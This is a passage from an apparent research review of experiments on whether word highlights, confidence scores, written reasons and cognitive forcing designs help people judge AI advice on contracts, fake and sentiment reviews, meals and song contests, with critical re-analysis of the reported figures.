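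Most readers did not change their answers, and many did not change their confidence either. Of the 36 who kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, 27 were as confident as before, four were more confident and five were less. Of the five who kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, four were as confident as before and one was less confident.

### Leaving most contracts to the AI

The researchers suspected that adding more information to a verdict would not solve the problem. To judge whether the verdict is right, a reader has to spend so much time on the contract that they hardly need the verdict. The researchers therefore considered deferral, in which a second model predicts where the first has made an error and sends only those cases to a person.

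They tried this with three language models from 2023 and 2024. Each received the contract, the claim and the verdict, and had to say whether a person should take over. The best, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task, found only 30% of the errors. The other two were also tested with the highlights. Recall for errors then fell from 10% to 5% for a trained Llama 2 model and from 17.5% to 15% for GPT-4o, which had seen some worked examples. The percentages fit a test with 40 errors, which would mean that Llama 2 caught two fewer errors with the highlights and GPT-4o one fewer. These differences are tiny, but if highlights showed when a verdict was wrong, one would expect at least one of the models to have made some use of them.

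### When every verdict was wrong

The researchers had no working deferral model, so they simulated a perfect one. They picked cases that Flan-T5-3B had got wrong according to the gold labels and told readers that the AI had most likely made a mistake. Twenty-three people saw highlights and 20 saw training examples. Each person was supposed to judge two contracts, but some ran out of time, which left 73 judgements.

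The average impact rating of 2.56, between "slightly" and "moderately", pools both kinds of explanation, so it is not a rating of highlights alone. Readers also commented on 55 of the 73 judgements, and the researchers sorted these comments into themes:

| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| The explanation pointed to relevant information | 49.1% |
| The reader used it to check or adjust a first answer | 16.4% |
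| It pointed to irrelevant or misleading passages | 10.1% |
| It did not help | 7.3% |

The comments in the largest group are mostly about faster searching. One reader wrote that the coloured phrases made it "easier and quickier to go through a document". Another was unsure whether a contract's definition of confidential information covered spoken information, but leaned towards thinking it did because the AI had highlighted "the relevant area". She used the highlighting to find the passage, but it also became a reason for her answer because she took it as a sign that the contract addressed the claim.

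Only about six comments fell under the theme of irrelevant passages. They include those from readers who benefited as the researchers had hoped, by noticing that the highlights did not fit the verdict, but not all of them describe a benefit. Readers who found the highlights unhelpful complained that too many places were coloured, and one said that looking through them had wasted a lot of time.

The comments support the experiment's main finding, that the highlights often marked a relevant passage beside a wrong verdict. A relevant passage is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. The researchers' warning did not prepare readers for this, because it suggested that the highlights would mark the wrong passages.

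The finding rests on readers' own judgement of what was relevant, and a relevant clause does not necessarily settle the claim. In 56 of the 73 judgements, the gold label was "not mentioned". If those labels are right, no decisive clause existed in those cases, and the highlights could at best have marked text on the same subject. Input×Gradient, the method that produced the highlights, always gives some words the highest scores, even when the correct answer depends on the absence of a clause. Readers seem to have had trouble with these cases, answering "not mentioned" in only 19 of the 56 and otherwise mostly deciding that the contract did address the claim. They answered "not mentioned" less often with highlights (7 of 29) than with training examples (12 of 27). This is what one would expect if highlighting the contract made a clause look decisive, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

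If highlights mostly speed up the search, simpler tools might work as well. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest comparing the model's highlights with "model-free" ones, which would colour the words that a contract shares with the claim. Readers could already search the contract for words of their choice, so a proper test would check whether the model's highlights save more time or prevent more errors than a keyword search. The experiment did not include that comparison.

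It also had no group without explanations. Readers who saw only the verdict and the warning might have rated the AI's information just as highly or judged the claims just as well. The researchers contrast the readers' poor results with those of the earlier trial, in which four of five people judged a long contract correctly without AI. But that trial paired contracts with randomly chosen claims, while this study used only cases the model had gotten wrong, so harder cases could explain the whole difference.

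### Errors in the answer key

Readers in the second experiment were right in 25 of 73 cases, or 34.2%, which is also their overall F1. Those with highlights were right in 11 of 38 cases and those with training examples in 14 of 35. Since the AI's verdict was wrong every time, a reader who ruled it out and guessed between the other two answers would have scored about 50%.

Readers who had been warned about the AI should not do worse than that, but five of them disagreed with the answers marked correct in the feedback. One objected that a contract did discuss information conveyed orally, contrary to the feedback.

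One of the researchers then rechecked 29 cases in which readers had commented on the highlights, and changed the gold label in 11 of them. One claim was that the recipient may keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying the rest. The gold label was "not mentioned", but a clause in the contract lets either party demand its information back, along with a written statement that the recipient has not knowingly kept any. The AI had answered "contradicts" and the reader agreed despite the warning, so both answers were wrong under the original label. The researcher agreed with them. The reader said the highlights had shown her where to look.

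With the revised labels, readers' F1 on the 29 cases rose from 34.9% to 79.4%, and the AI's rose from 0% to 27.3%. The AI's increase weakens the main finding somewhat, because some of its verdicts that had been labeled wrong and appeared beside relevant passages were actually right. In those cases the warning was misleading, and some readers resisted it for good reason.

The revised scores probably overstate the readers' accuracy. The researcher changed a label only when his or her reasoning matched the reader's and both disagreed with the original label, so the recheck could raise a reader's score but never lower it. A fairer test would have a lawyer relabel the cases, including those readers had got right, without seeing the readers' answers. But even if such a test confirmed only half of the 11 changes, the error rate in the answer key would be high for an experiment that depends on knowing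 who was wrong.

The first experiment used labels from the same dataset, so it has the same problem. Wrong labels have a limited effect on the many cases in which the AI matches the key, but a much larger one on the 27 or so supposed errors in each presentation. Cases with wrong labels are especially likely to be among those errors, because an AI that answers them correctly will disagree with the key. Some readers whom the researchers counted as following wrong advice may therefore have been following good advice, and would then have received feedback that they had harmed their client. This is another reason not to read much into the drop from 26.9% to 14.8%.

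Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues nevertheless used the 34.2% to estimate what deferral could achieve. A perfect deferral model would leave the AI with the 88.7% of cases that it gets right and send the other 11.3% to experts:

0.887 × 100% + 0.113 × 34.2% = 92.6%

They point out that this is 13.9 points better than the best combination of reader and AI in the first experiment, and that it would cut the experts' work on the 2,091 test pairs from 123 hours to 14. The comparison overstates the benefit of deferral, because the first experiment used equal numbers of each label, while the estimate uses the natural mix, in which hard contradictions are rarer. The AI alone is right in 88.7% of the same cases, so the experts add 3.9 points. Even this small gain assumes a deferral model that finds every error, but the best one the researchers built missed 70% of them.

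## Word highlights on reviews: detecting fakes and judging sentiment

Readers of contracts used highlights mainly to find the relevant clause. A customer review is short enough to read in full, so highlights save little searching and can improve decisions only by showing readers which words matter. Researchers have tested this on a hard task and an easy one. People do about as well as chance at telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, but they can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, a book or a film.

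### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and online workers had invented the rest. The model was a simple linear classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and classifies a review as fake or genuine based on the sum of the weights. It correctly classified about 87% of the 320 reviews held out from training. The weights show which words count most, so the researchers did not need an approximate method such as LIME to make the highlights.

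Each group in the experiment had 80 online workers, who each judged 20 reviews after practising on three. Some workers had no help. Others saw the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted, but not the model's verdict. The highlights were either a single colour or shades of blue that grew darker with the weight. They did not show whether a word pointed to a fake or a genuine review, because that would have revealed the verdict. Another group saw two similar reviews from the training data, one fake and one genuine. The remaining groups saw the model's verdict alone, with one of these aids, or with a statement that the model was about 87% accurate.

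| What people saw | Accuracy | Points above no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.1% | |
| Highlighted words, no verdict | slightly higher | fewer than with the verdict |
| Verdict | 61.9% | 10.8 |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 18.6 |
| Verdict and shaded words | 72.5% | 21.4 |
| Verdict and stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% | 23.5 |
| The model alone | 87% | 35.9 |

The verdict alone added 10.8 points, and highlighting words as well added another 10.6. Without the verdict, highlighted words produced only a small gain, though it is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing "my" highlighted helps readers very little if they don't know whether it suggests a fake or a genuine review. Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain came from the practice reviews. One worker had noticed that the fake practice review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for those words afterwards.

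Why did the shaded words help so much more beside a verdict? Mostly, it seems, because they made people follow it. Workers who saw both agreed with the model in 78.7% of cases. Lai and Tan call this trust, although it is a measure of behaviour. If *a* is the share of right verdicts that people followed and *b* the share of wrong ones, then

0.87*a* + 0.13*b* = 0.787 (agreement)

0.87*a* + 0.13(1 − *b*) = 0.725 (accuracy)

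which gives an *a* of about 0.79 and a *b* of about 0.74. People followed wrong verdicts almost as often as right ones, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two in this group. Accuracy rose because the model was usually right.

The researchers also highlighted words at random for one group. These people still agreed with the model in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than people who saw the verdict alone. Someone who agrees that often but can't tell when the model is wrong will be right about 67% of the time, five points more than the group with the verdict alone. By this rough estimate, about half of the gain in accuracy from highlighting didn't depend on which words were highlighted. The other half suggests that people did get something from the real weights, though perhaps only a stronger impression that the model was reliable.

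Statements about the model's accuracy had a similar effect, even discouraging ones. Some workers were told, falsely, that the model was about 50% accurate, which would have made it useless. They still did better than workers who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the statement added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times", the advantage was no longer detectable.

At the end, workers said whether they had found the hints useful. Among those who saw the model's verdict with highlighted words, the ones who said yes were significantly more accurate. The same was true in the group that saw the verdict with random words highlighted. This is more likely because people who valued the hints followed the model more, which improved their accuracy, than because they knew when highlights helped them. In the two groups that saw highlighted words without a verdict, people who found them useful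 did no better than those who didn't.

Lai and Tan collected only one answer per review, so they could not compute relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues showed LIME highlights on hotel reviews and gave wrong advice half of the time, a much harsher test for highlights that mainly persuade. Such highlights should raise relative AI reliance, lower relative self-reliance and leave accuracy about the same. If Lai and Tan's workers had also received wrong advice half of the time and still followed 79% of right verdicts and 74% of wrong ones, they would have been right only about 53% of the time.

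### Written reasons instead of coloured words

People trying to spot fake reviews rarely go by single words. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues interviewed ten people, who mentioned cues such as excessive detail, one-sided praise, contradictions and repeated urging to buy. They put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0, a 2025 system, which classified reviews and listed its reasons briefly. One reason it gave for suspecting a review was that the reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

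The researchers compared these lists with word highlights from a separate fake-review classifier. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a model's output back through its layers to give each word a score. In the experiment, 166 online participants saw both explanations side by side for six reviews and said which was better. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the averages were:

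| Quality | Average |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants' comments on the highlights were mostly critical. Many found them arbitrary or hard to follow, and one asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining why the word was relevant. A few liked being able to take in the colours quickly. Several wanted a short written explanation with a few well-chosen highlights.

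Participants' preference is clear, but we can't tell whether the preferred explanation improves decisions, because Naveed and colleagues did not measure whether participants judged the reviews correctly with either explanation. The decision-support score only reflects participants' opinions of statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision". ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive list of reasons for a wrong verdict. On a real shopping site they sometimes would, and the more persuasive explanation could then do more harm.

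Participants' scores for the six qualities, apart from mental effort, were very closely correlated. The correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability and 0.96 between trust and decision support. People seem to have formed one overall impression and reported it several times. A decision support score of this kind adds almost no information to a satisfaction score.

The comparison also somewhat favored the written explanations. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to make them convincing and trustworthy, while the highlights came with no explanatory text. In the example they print, the highlighted review also has no capital letters or punctuation, which would make any text harder to follow. The written explanations follow cues from the interviews, so they may have little to do with how ChatGPT reached its verdict.

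Still, the complaint that highlights come without a reason fits the small gain that Lai and Tan found from highlights without a verdict. It also points to an advantage of the written lists. A shopper can check whether a reviewer contradicts himself about who received the present, but shading single words can't show her a contradiction to check.

### Judging whether a review is positive

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had made people more accurate, including Lai and Tan's. In every one, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would help people who were about as accurate as the AI. Such people would gain little by following it blindly, and each side could correct the other's mistakes.

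The researchers chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews for people to classify as positive or negative. In trials, people working without help correctly classified about 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on 42 of each 50, or 84%. About 100 online workers took part in each condition. The workers saw the right answer after every review and earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

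All participants who had AI help saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw LIME highlights for the predicted sentiment, and a third saw highlights for both sentiments in different colours, so a review the AI classified as positive also had its most negative words marked. A fourth group saw the one-sided highlights when the AI was confident and the two-sided ones when it was not. A fifth saw phrases that one of the researchers had highlighted by hand.

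On beer reviews, people without help were right 82% of the time in the main experiment. With the AI's verdict and confidence they reached 89%, better than either they or the AI managed alone. With one-sided highlights added they reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for book reviews were similar, except that the AI's help improved accuracy much less. No kind of highlight was significantly better than confidence alone, not even the hand-picked phrases, so the lack of improvement can't be due only to LIME or to the words RoBERTa relied on.

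These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews, one-sided highlights made people somewhat more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Since the AI was right on 84% of reviews, a 5-point loss on the reviews it got wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, and a gain of about 1 point on the other reviews would offset that.

On book reviews, by contrast, people with one-sided highlights did 5% better on the AI's errors than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to a human reader, and that participants learned from them to be wary of the AI. Among participants who judged book reviews, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested, but it makes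 sense that a highlight persuades people less when they already know the answer.

The two-sided highlights were meant to stop people from reading one favourable sentence and missing a bad ending. People who saw them agreed with the AI less often on reviews where its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve. This may be because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence, so people who merely became more sceptical would reject more good advice than bad.

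The AI's confidence score was also hard to improve on as a guide to its errors. The AI made seven of its eight errors on those 25 reviews, so it was wrong on 28% of them and 4% of the rest. A participant could learn to be careful when confidence was below about 89% without looking at the highlights. About a quarter of the participants who mentioned using the confidence score said they had a cut-off like this.

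People still gave higher ratings to the hand-picked phrases, even though they did not make better decisions with them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the phrases said that the AI's assistance had helped, against 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. Asked about the explanations themselves, 53% found the hand-picked ones useful on beer reviews, against 38% for the comparable LIME highlights. The researchers did not test these differences in ratings for significance.

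Some of these people may have been right that the highlights helped, but with speed rather than accuracy. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews said they used them to read faster. Bansal and colleagues did not examine whether the highlights saved time.

### Highlights filtered by human judgement

LIME often highlights words such as "this" or "movie", which no person would use to judge whether a review is favourable. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing the colour from such words would help. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on only 200 film reviews so that it would make a fair number of mistakes, and it was right 85.2% of the time.

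To build the filter, the researchers asked people to mark the words that mattered for the sentiment in ten sample reviews. A second, much simpler model learned from these choices to predict which words people would consider relevant in other reviews. Participants with the filter saw LIME's ten words in blue for positive and red for negative, with those predicted to be irrelevant greyed out. The control group saw all ten in colour. Each participant judged 20 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong for half of them.

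In the first experiment, the 118 participants provided their own choices for the filter. In the second, which had 161 participants, the filter used choices made by people in the first. Some participants in the second experiment judged the same 20 reviews as before, and others judged randomly drawn ones.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Overreliance | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices, same 20 reviews | No detectable change | No detectable change | Higher |
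| Others' choices, same 20 reviews | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Others' choices, random reviews | 74.6% to 81.8% | 44.4% to 31.5% | No detectable change |

In the first experiment, people rated the AI's information as more helpful even though their decisions had not improved. People whose decisions did improve rated it no more helpful. Lai and colleagues attribute the higher ratings in the first experiment to the chance to shape the explanations. Before answering the question, those participants had spent ten reviews teaching the system what they thought was important. They rated the AI more highly even though they also found the task more mentally demanding.

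Nearly all of the gain on random reviews came from people rejecting wrong advice, which makes it a different kind of improvement from the one on fake hotel reviews. Overall agreement with the AI fell from 69.0% with ordinary highlights to 63.3% with filtered ones. Since half of the advice was right, these figures imply that the share of right advice people followed barely changed, from about 94% to 95%. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise only from about 88% to 91%.

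The filter plausibly helps by giving people a better mix of colours. When the AI was wrong, only 35.9% of the ordinary highlights supported the correct answer, compared with 43.5% of the filtered ones. Many of the words that had misled the model were ones people would dismiss, and turning them grey made the words that contradicted the verdict stand out more. The filter draws on people's knowledge of what praise and complaint look like, and it would have no such knowledge to draw on for fake reviews, since people don't know which words to trust.

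The filter made no detectable difference on the fixed set of 20 reviews in either experiment, and accuracy tended to be lower with it. Lai and colleagues found that mistakes on this set were concentrated in two reviews, and they consider the random sample more informative. They are probably right, but each condition had only about 40 people, and a result that depends so heavily on the choice of reviews needs repeating.

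### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People alone | AI | Highlights compared with | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan | 51.1% | 87% | Verdict alone | +10.6 points |
| Beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues | 82% | 84% | Verdict and confidence | −1 point, not significant |
| Random film reviews, Lai and colleagues | Not measured | 50% | Verdict and unfiltered highlights | +7.2 points |

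The accuracy gap between people and the AI explains much of the gain on fake reviews. The AI was 36 points more accurate than people alone, so almost anything that made people agree with it was bound to raise their accuracy. For beer reviews the gap was about 2 points, so agreement by itself did very little to raise accuracy.

Human skill matters because it lets people reject bad advice. With ordinary highlights, people judging film reviews followed about 94% of the AI's right verdicts and 44% of its wrong ones. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake followed right and wrong verdicts at nearly the same rate, 79% and 74%. Someone who knows what a favourable film review sounds like can see when a highlighted word has misled the AI, but someone who can't recognise a fake review has to trust the highlight. Skilled people also need less help, which may be why the AI's advice added so little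 on book reviews.

The age of the models affects these comparisons too. Sentiment models already reached almost 95% on film reviews when Lai and colleagues ran their experiments, and a better model leaves fewer errors for a reader to catch. Researchers had paid people to write the fake hotel reviews. Fakes written by current language models may differ from real reviews in other words, or in no words that a simple classifier could use, so the 87% is weak evidence of how well such software would do today. People's reactions to coloured words beside a verdict probably change more slowly.

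The two main experiments also look more contradictory than they are because they compared highlights with different baselines. In Lai and Tan's experiment, highlighted words clearly helped people more than the AI's verdict alone, but one sentence about the model's accuracy helped at least as much (74.6% against 72.5%). Bansal and colleagues showed everyone a confidence score from the start, and adding highlights brought no further benefit. In both experiments, people got as much from a number describing the AI's reliability as from highlights.

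Filtered highlights have not been tested against a confidence score. Every group in the experiments by Lai and colleagues saw some kind of highlights, so none saw the AI's verdict alone or with only a confidence score. Ordinary highlights may have misled people about the AI's errors, as they did with the beer reviews, and the filter may only have undone part of that harm. Showing one group filtered highlights and another a confidence score, on the same random reviews, would settle whether the 7-point gain makes the filter worth building.

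## Meals and song contests: ratings that did not match decisions

In the film-review experiments, filtered highlights raised ratings in one version and accuracy in another, but the researchers had not set out to study that mismatch. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) made the mismatch their main question in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They tested whether ratings show how well people decide with an AI's help, and whether an easier task can stand in for real decisions.

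### Predicting the AI and deciding for oneself

In the easier task, called a proxy task, the participant predicts the AI's answer instead of answering the question herself. Her score shows how well she understands the AI, but she has to study the explanation to do the task, whereas she can ignore it when she makes her own decisions.

Both online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and the same question, whether fat made up at least a certain share of the meal's nutrients. A simulated AI, built to be right 75% of the time, answered it for each meal. In the prediction experiment, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 workers judged the meals themselves: 18 without help, 19 with the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 with the recommendation and an explanation.

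Everyone who saw explanations saw two styles, each for 12 meals. The style the researchers call inductive showed four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and the deductive style listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Both styles could reveal mistakes. One ingredient list included avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. In another case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a viewer could notice by comparing the photographs. Neither style highlights part of the picture, but the ingredient list is similar to a highlight because it names the parts that the AI supposedly used.

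| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decisions: examples | Own decisions: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Chosen as more trusted | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Helpfulness, 1 to 5 | not asked | not asked | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Chosen as more helpful | not asked | not asked | 32% | 68% |
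| Accuracy when the AI was right | not reported | not reported | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions trusted the ingredient lists more, preferred them and more often called them helpful. Yet when the AI was wrong, they were right only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, against 63% with examples. All three ratings therefore favoured the explanation that was worse at exposing errors. (The gap between the average helpfulness scores was borderline, but people's direct choice between the two styles was clear.)

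The proxy task was also misleading. People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the examples, while people who made decisions preferred the other style. The predictions were equally accurate with both styles, so they did not reveal the 15-point difference in catching errors.

Ratings and accuracy both improved when the recommendation came with an explanation. Trust rose from 3.17 to 3.56, helpfulness from 3.26 to 3.78 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. A designer who relied on the ratings would have been right to add an explanation, but would have picked the style that exposed fewer errors.

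How much that choice matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles. When the AI was right, people were 3 points more accurate with ingredient lists than with examples, but this may be chance. If the difference is real and *a* is the share of right advice, switching from ingredient lists to examples changes accuracy by 0.15(1 − *a*) − 0.03*a*. This change is zero when the AI is right five times out of six. If the AI is right more often than that, ingredient lists, which people preferred, would also give slightly more accurate decisions.

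Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the pattern. People in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making their own decisions could avoid this effort by accepting the AI's answer, and may have taken the lists' difficulty as a sign of competence. The researchers report no effort ratings from the decision experiment, so this explanation is a guess. They repeated both online experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

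The researchers also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and nine trusted them more, as in the prediction experiment. The researchers think talking about the explanations made these people study them. Graduate students may also just differ from online workers. Many of the 11 said examples made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples.

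### Making people think before they see the advice

If people skip explanations to save effort, an interface could make skipping harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to do this, which they called cognitive forcing functions. People either had to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then have the chance to revise it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

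The 199 online workers in the analysis had to make meals healthier by removing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replacing it with something similar in flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. The simulated AI suggested removing the right ingredient in 75% of cases, and otherwise overlooked it and suggested removing another. Each person tried two designs, and some of these designs came from conditions the researchers did not report.

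| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of what to remove | | 64% | 48% |
| Best swap overall, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best swap overall, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong swap | | 30% | 26% |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
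| "I would like to use this system frequently", 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

When the AI was wrong about what to remove, forcing people to think cut overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without AI still did much better on these meals. For the complete swap, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

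Accuracy across all meals did not improve. Since the forced group did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, it must have done worse on the rest. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67% of the forced group removed the right ingredient, compared with 72% of people given ordinary explanations. The designs therefore reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad, though they reduced reliance on bad advice more.

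The evidence that people disliked these designs is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People did rate the designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but average trust and preference did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The claimed trade-off rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they trusted and preferred least. Part of this may reflect differences between people rather than designs. Preference was also lower where people more often found the right ingredient with correct help from the AI, so skilled participants may simply have liked the AI less.

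People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median.

| | High: explanation at once | High: forced | Low: explanation at once | Low: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Best swap overall, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
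| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Preference | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

People who enjoy thinking gained more on the complete swap, and they also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less. The researchers worry that such designs could widen the gap between these people and those who enjoy thinking less, because the first group already performed better. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient. On the complete swap, the gain was significant in only one group, which doesn't establish that the gains differed, and the researchers report no direct test of that difference.

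Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load. But users considered another exercise more helpful, in which they imagined how the result would change if a step in the plan changed. The mismatch between ratings and decisions thus also appeared with generative AI and a different kind of task.

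### Explanations with nothing behind them

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested what they call bogus explanations, which are plausible but not at all faithful. Eighty people each judged whether ten songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest between 1980 and 1998, using the lyrics and a 20-second extract. They then saw suggestions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time, and could change their answers.

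Half of the participants also read an explanation written by ChatGPT, which was then less than a year old. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most. Some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have known about from the artist's name, country and lyrics. None of the participants remarked on this.

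Seven of the 40 people given explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without them. The group with explanations also gave the AI a lower chance of predicting the next winner, but distrusted it less. Their median trust score was −0.22, compared with −0.55 for the other group, on a scale from −2 to 2.

The mismatch that Spillner and colleagues report between what people said and what they did is very uncertain. Both groups switched in an average of 8% of disagreements, and the study found no statistically significant differences. Only 31 people answered the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also been more accurate before seeing any AI suggestions (70% against 63%), so its members had less reason to switch. Within that group, people who reported more trust tended to switch more often, so individuals' ratings were consistent with their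 behaviour.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), ratings and behaviour rose together. The idea came from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people at a library photocopier were asked to let someone else go first. When that person wanted to make only five copies, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. The reason "because I have to make copies" gave no information, but 93% agreed when they heard it.

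Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real explanations, which gave more detail about the calculation and how certain the system was. Two people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten who saw real explanations. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other two groups.

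Ten people per group is too few to be sure of any of this. The placebo also had some content, a promise that the recommendation would give "the best result". All four people who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. Whether salad was the right choice is a matter of opinion, so the experiment can't show that the explanations led anyone to make a mistake.

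Eiband and colleagues recommend placebo explanations as a baseline for real ones. The equivalent for highlights is colouring words at random, which made Lai and Tan's participants follow the AI more often. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), however, explanations, some of them random, did not raise reported trust in any condition. They lowered it with the most accurate system, and changed neither reported trust nor behaviour with a system that was nearly always wrong.

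### What a trust rating can predict

Ratings and behaviour matched again in a larger experiment. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues gave 162 people classification tasks whose answers were hard to check. The system guessed at random and was right half of the time. One group also saw explanations designed to make the guesses look justified. These participants rated their trust in the system higher, switched to its answers more often and felt more confident about their final answers.

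The group that reported more trust did rely on the system more, but the ratings did not show whether relying on it was wise. Because the system's answers were guesses, switching to them could improve people's accuracy only if their own first answers were worse than guesses. Similarly, in the carbohydrate experiment, people who reported more trust were more likely to follow the AI's choice of what to remove when it was wrong, but not when it was right.

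The mismatch between ratings and decisions is narrower than the titles of some of these papers imply. Trust ratings were often higher when people followed the AI more, but in the two larger food studies, they were also higher for designs or systems with which people caught fewer errors. These results do not show that ratings and decisions usually diverge, and they are only indirect evidence about highlights, which none of the food or song experiments tested.

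### Whether people will use the tool

Ratings might still help predict whether people will adopt a tool. Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, in *Explanation matters*, treat explanations as a promising way to increase AI adoption. Buçinca and colleagues accept that users may resist designs that force them to think. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* also calls ratings valuable, as long as they only supplement measures of performance.

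The ratings in these experiments are weak evidence about adoption, though, because agreeing after a paid 15-minute session that one "would like to use this system frequently" is very different from using it at work for a year. People also preferred the forcing designs to having no AI (3.62 versus 3.13), which suggests that they might dislike the extra effort but keep using the tool.

A more serious problem is that the forcing designs did not raise overall accuracy. An office would benefit from them only if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, or if its AI is wrong more often than the one in the experiment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest using the strongest designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also spare users most of the effort. But the system would then need to predict when its advice is likely to be wrong,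 which the models in the contract research did poorly.

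## Checking a language model's answers to questions

Researchers can test highlights more directly than in the meal and song experiments by giving people a question, a short passage and an AI's answer, and asking whether the answer is right. People don't need to know the subject, because anyone can check the answer by reading the passage carefully.

### Highlights from people and from machines

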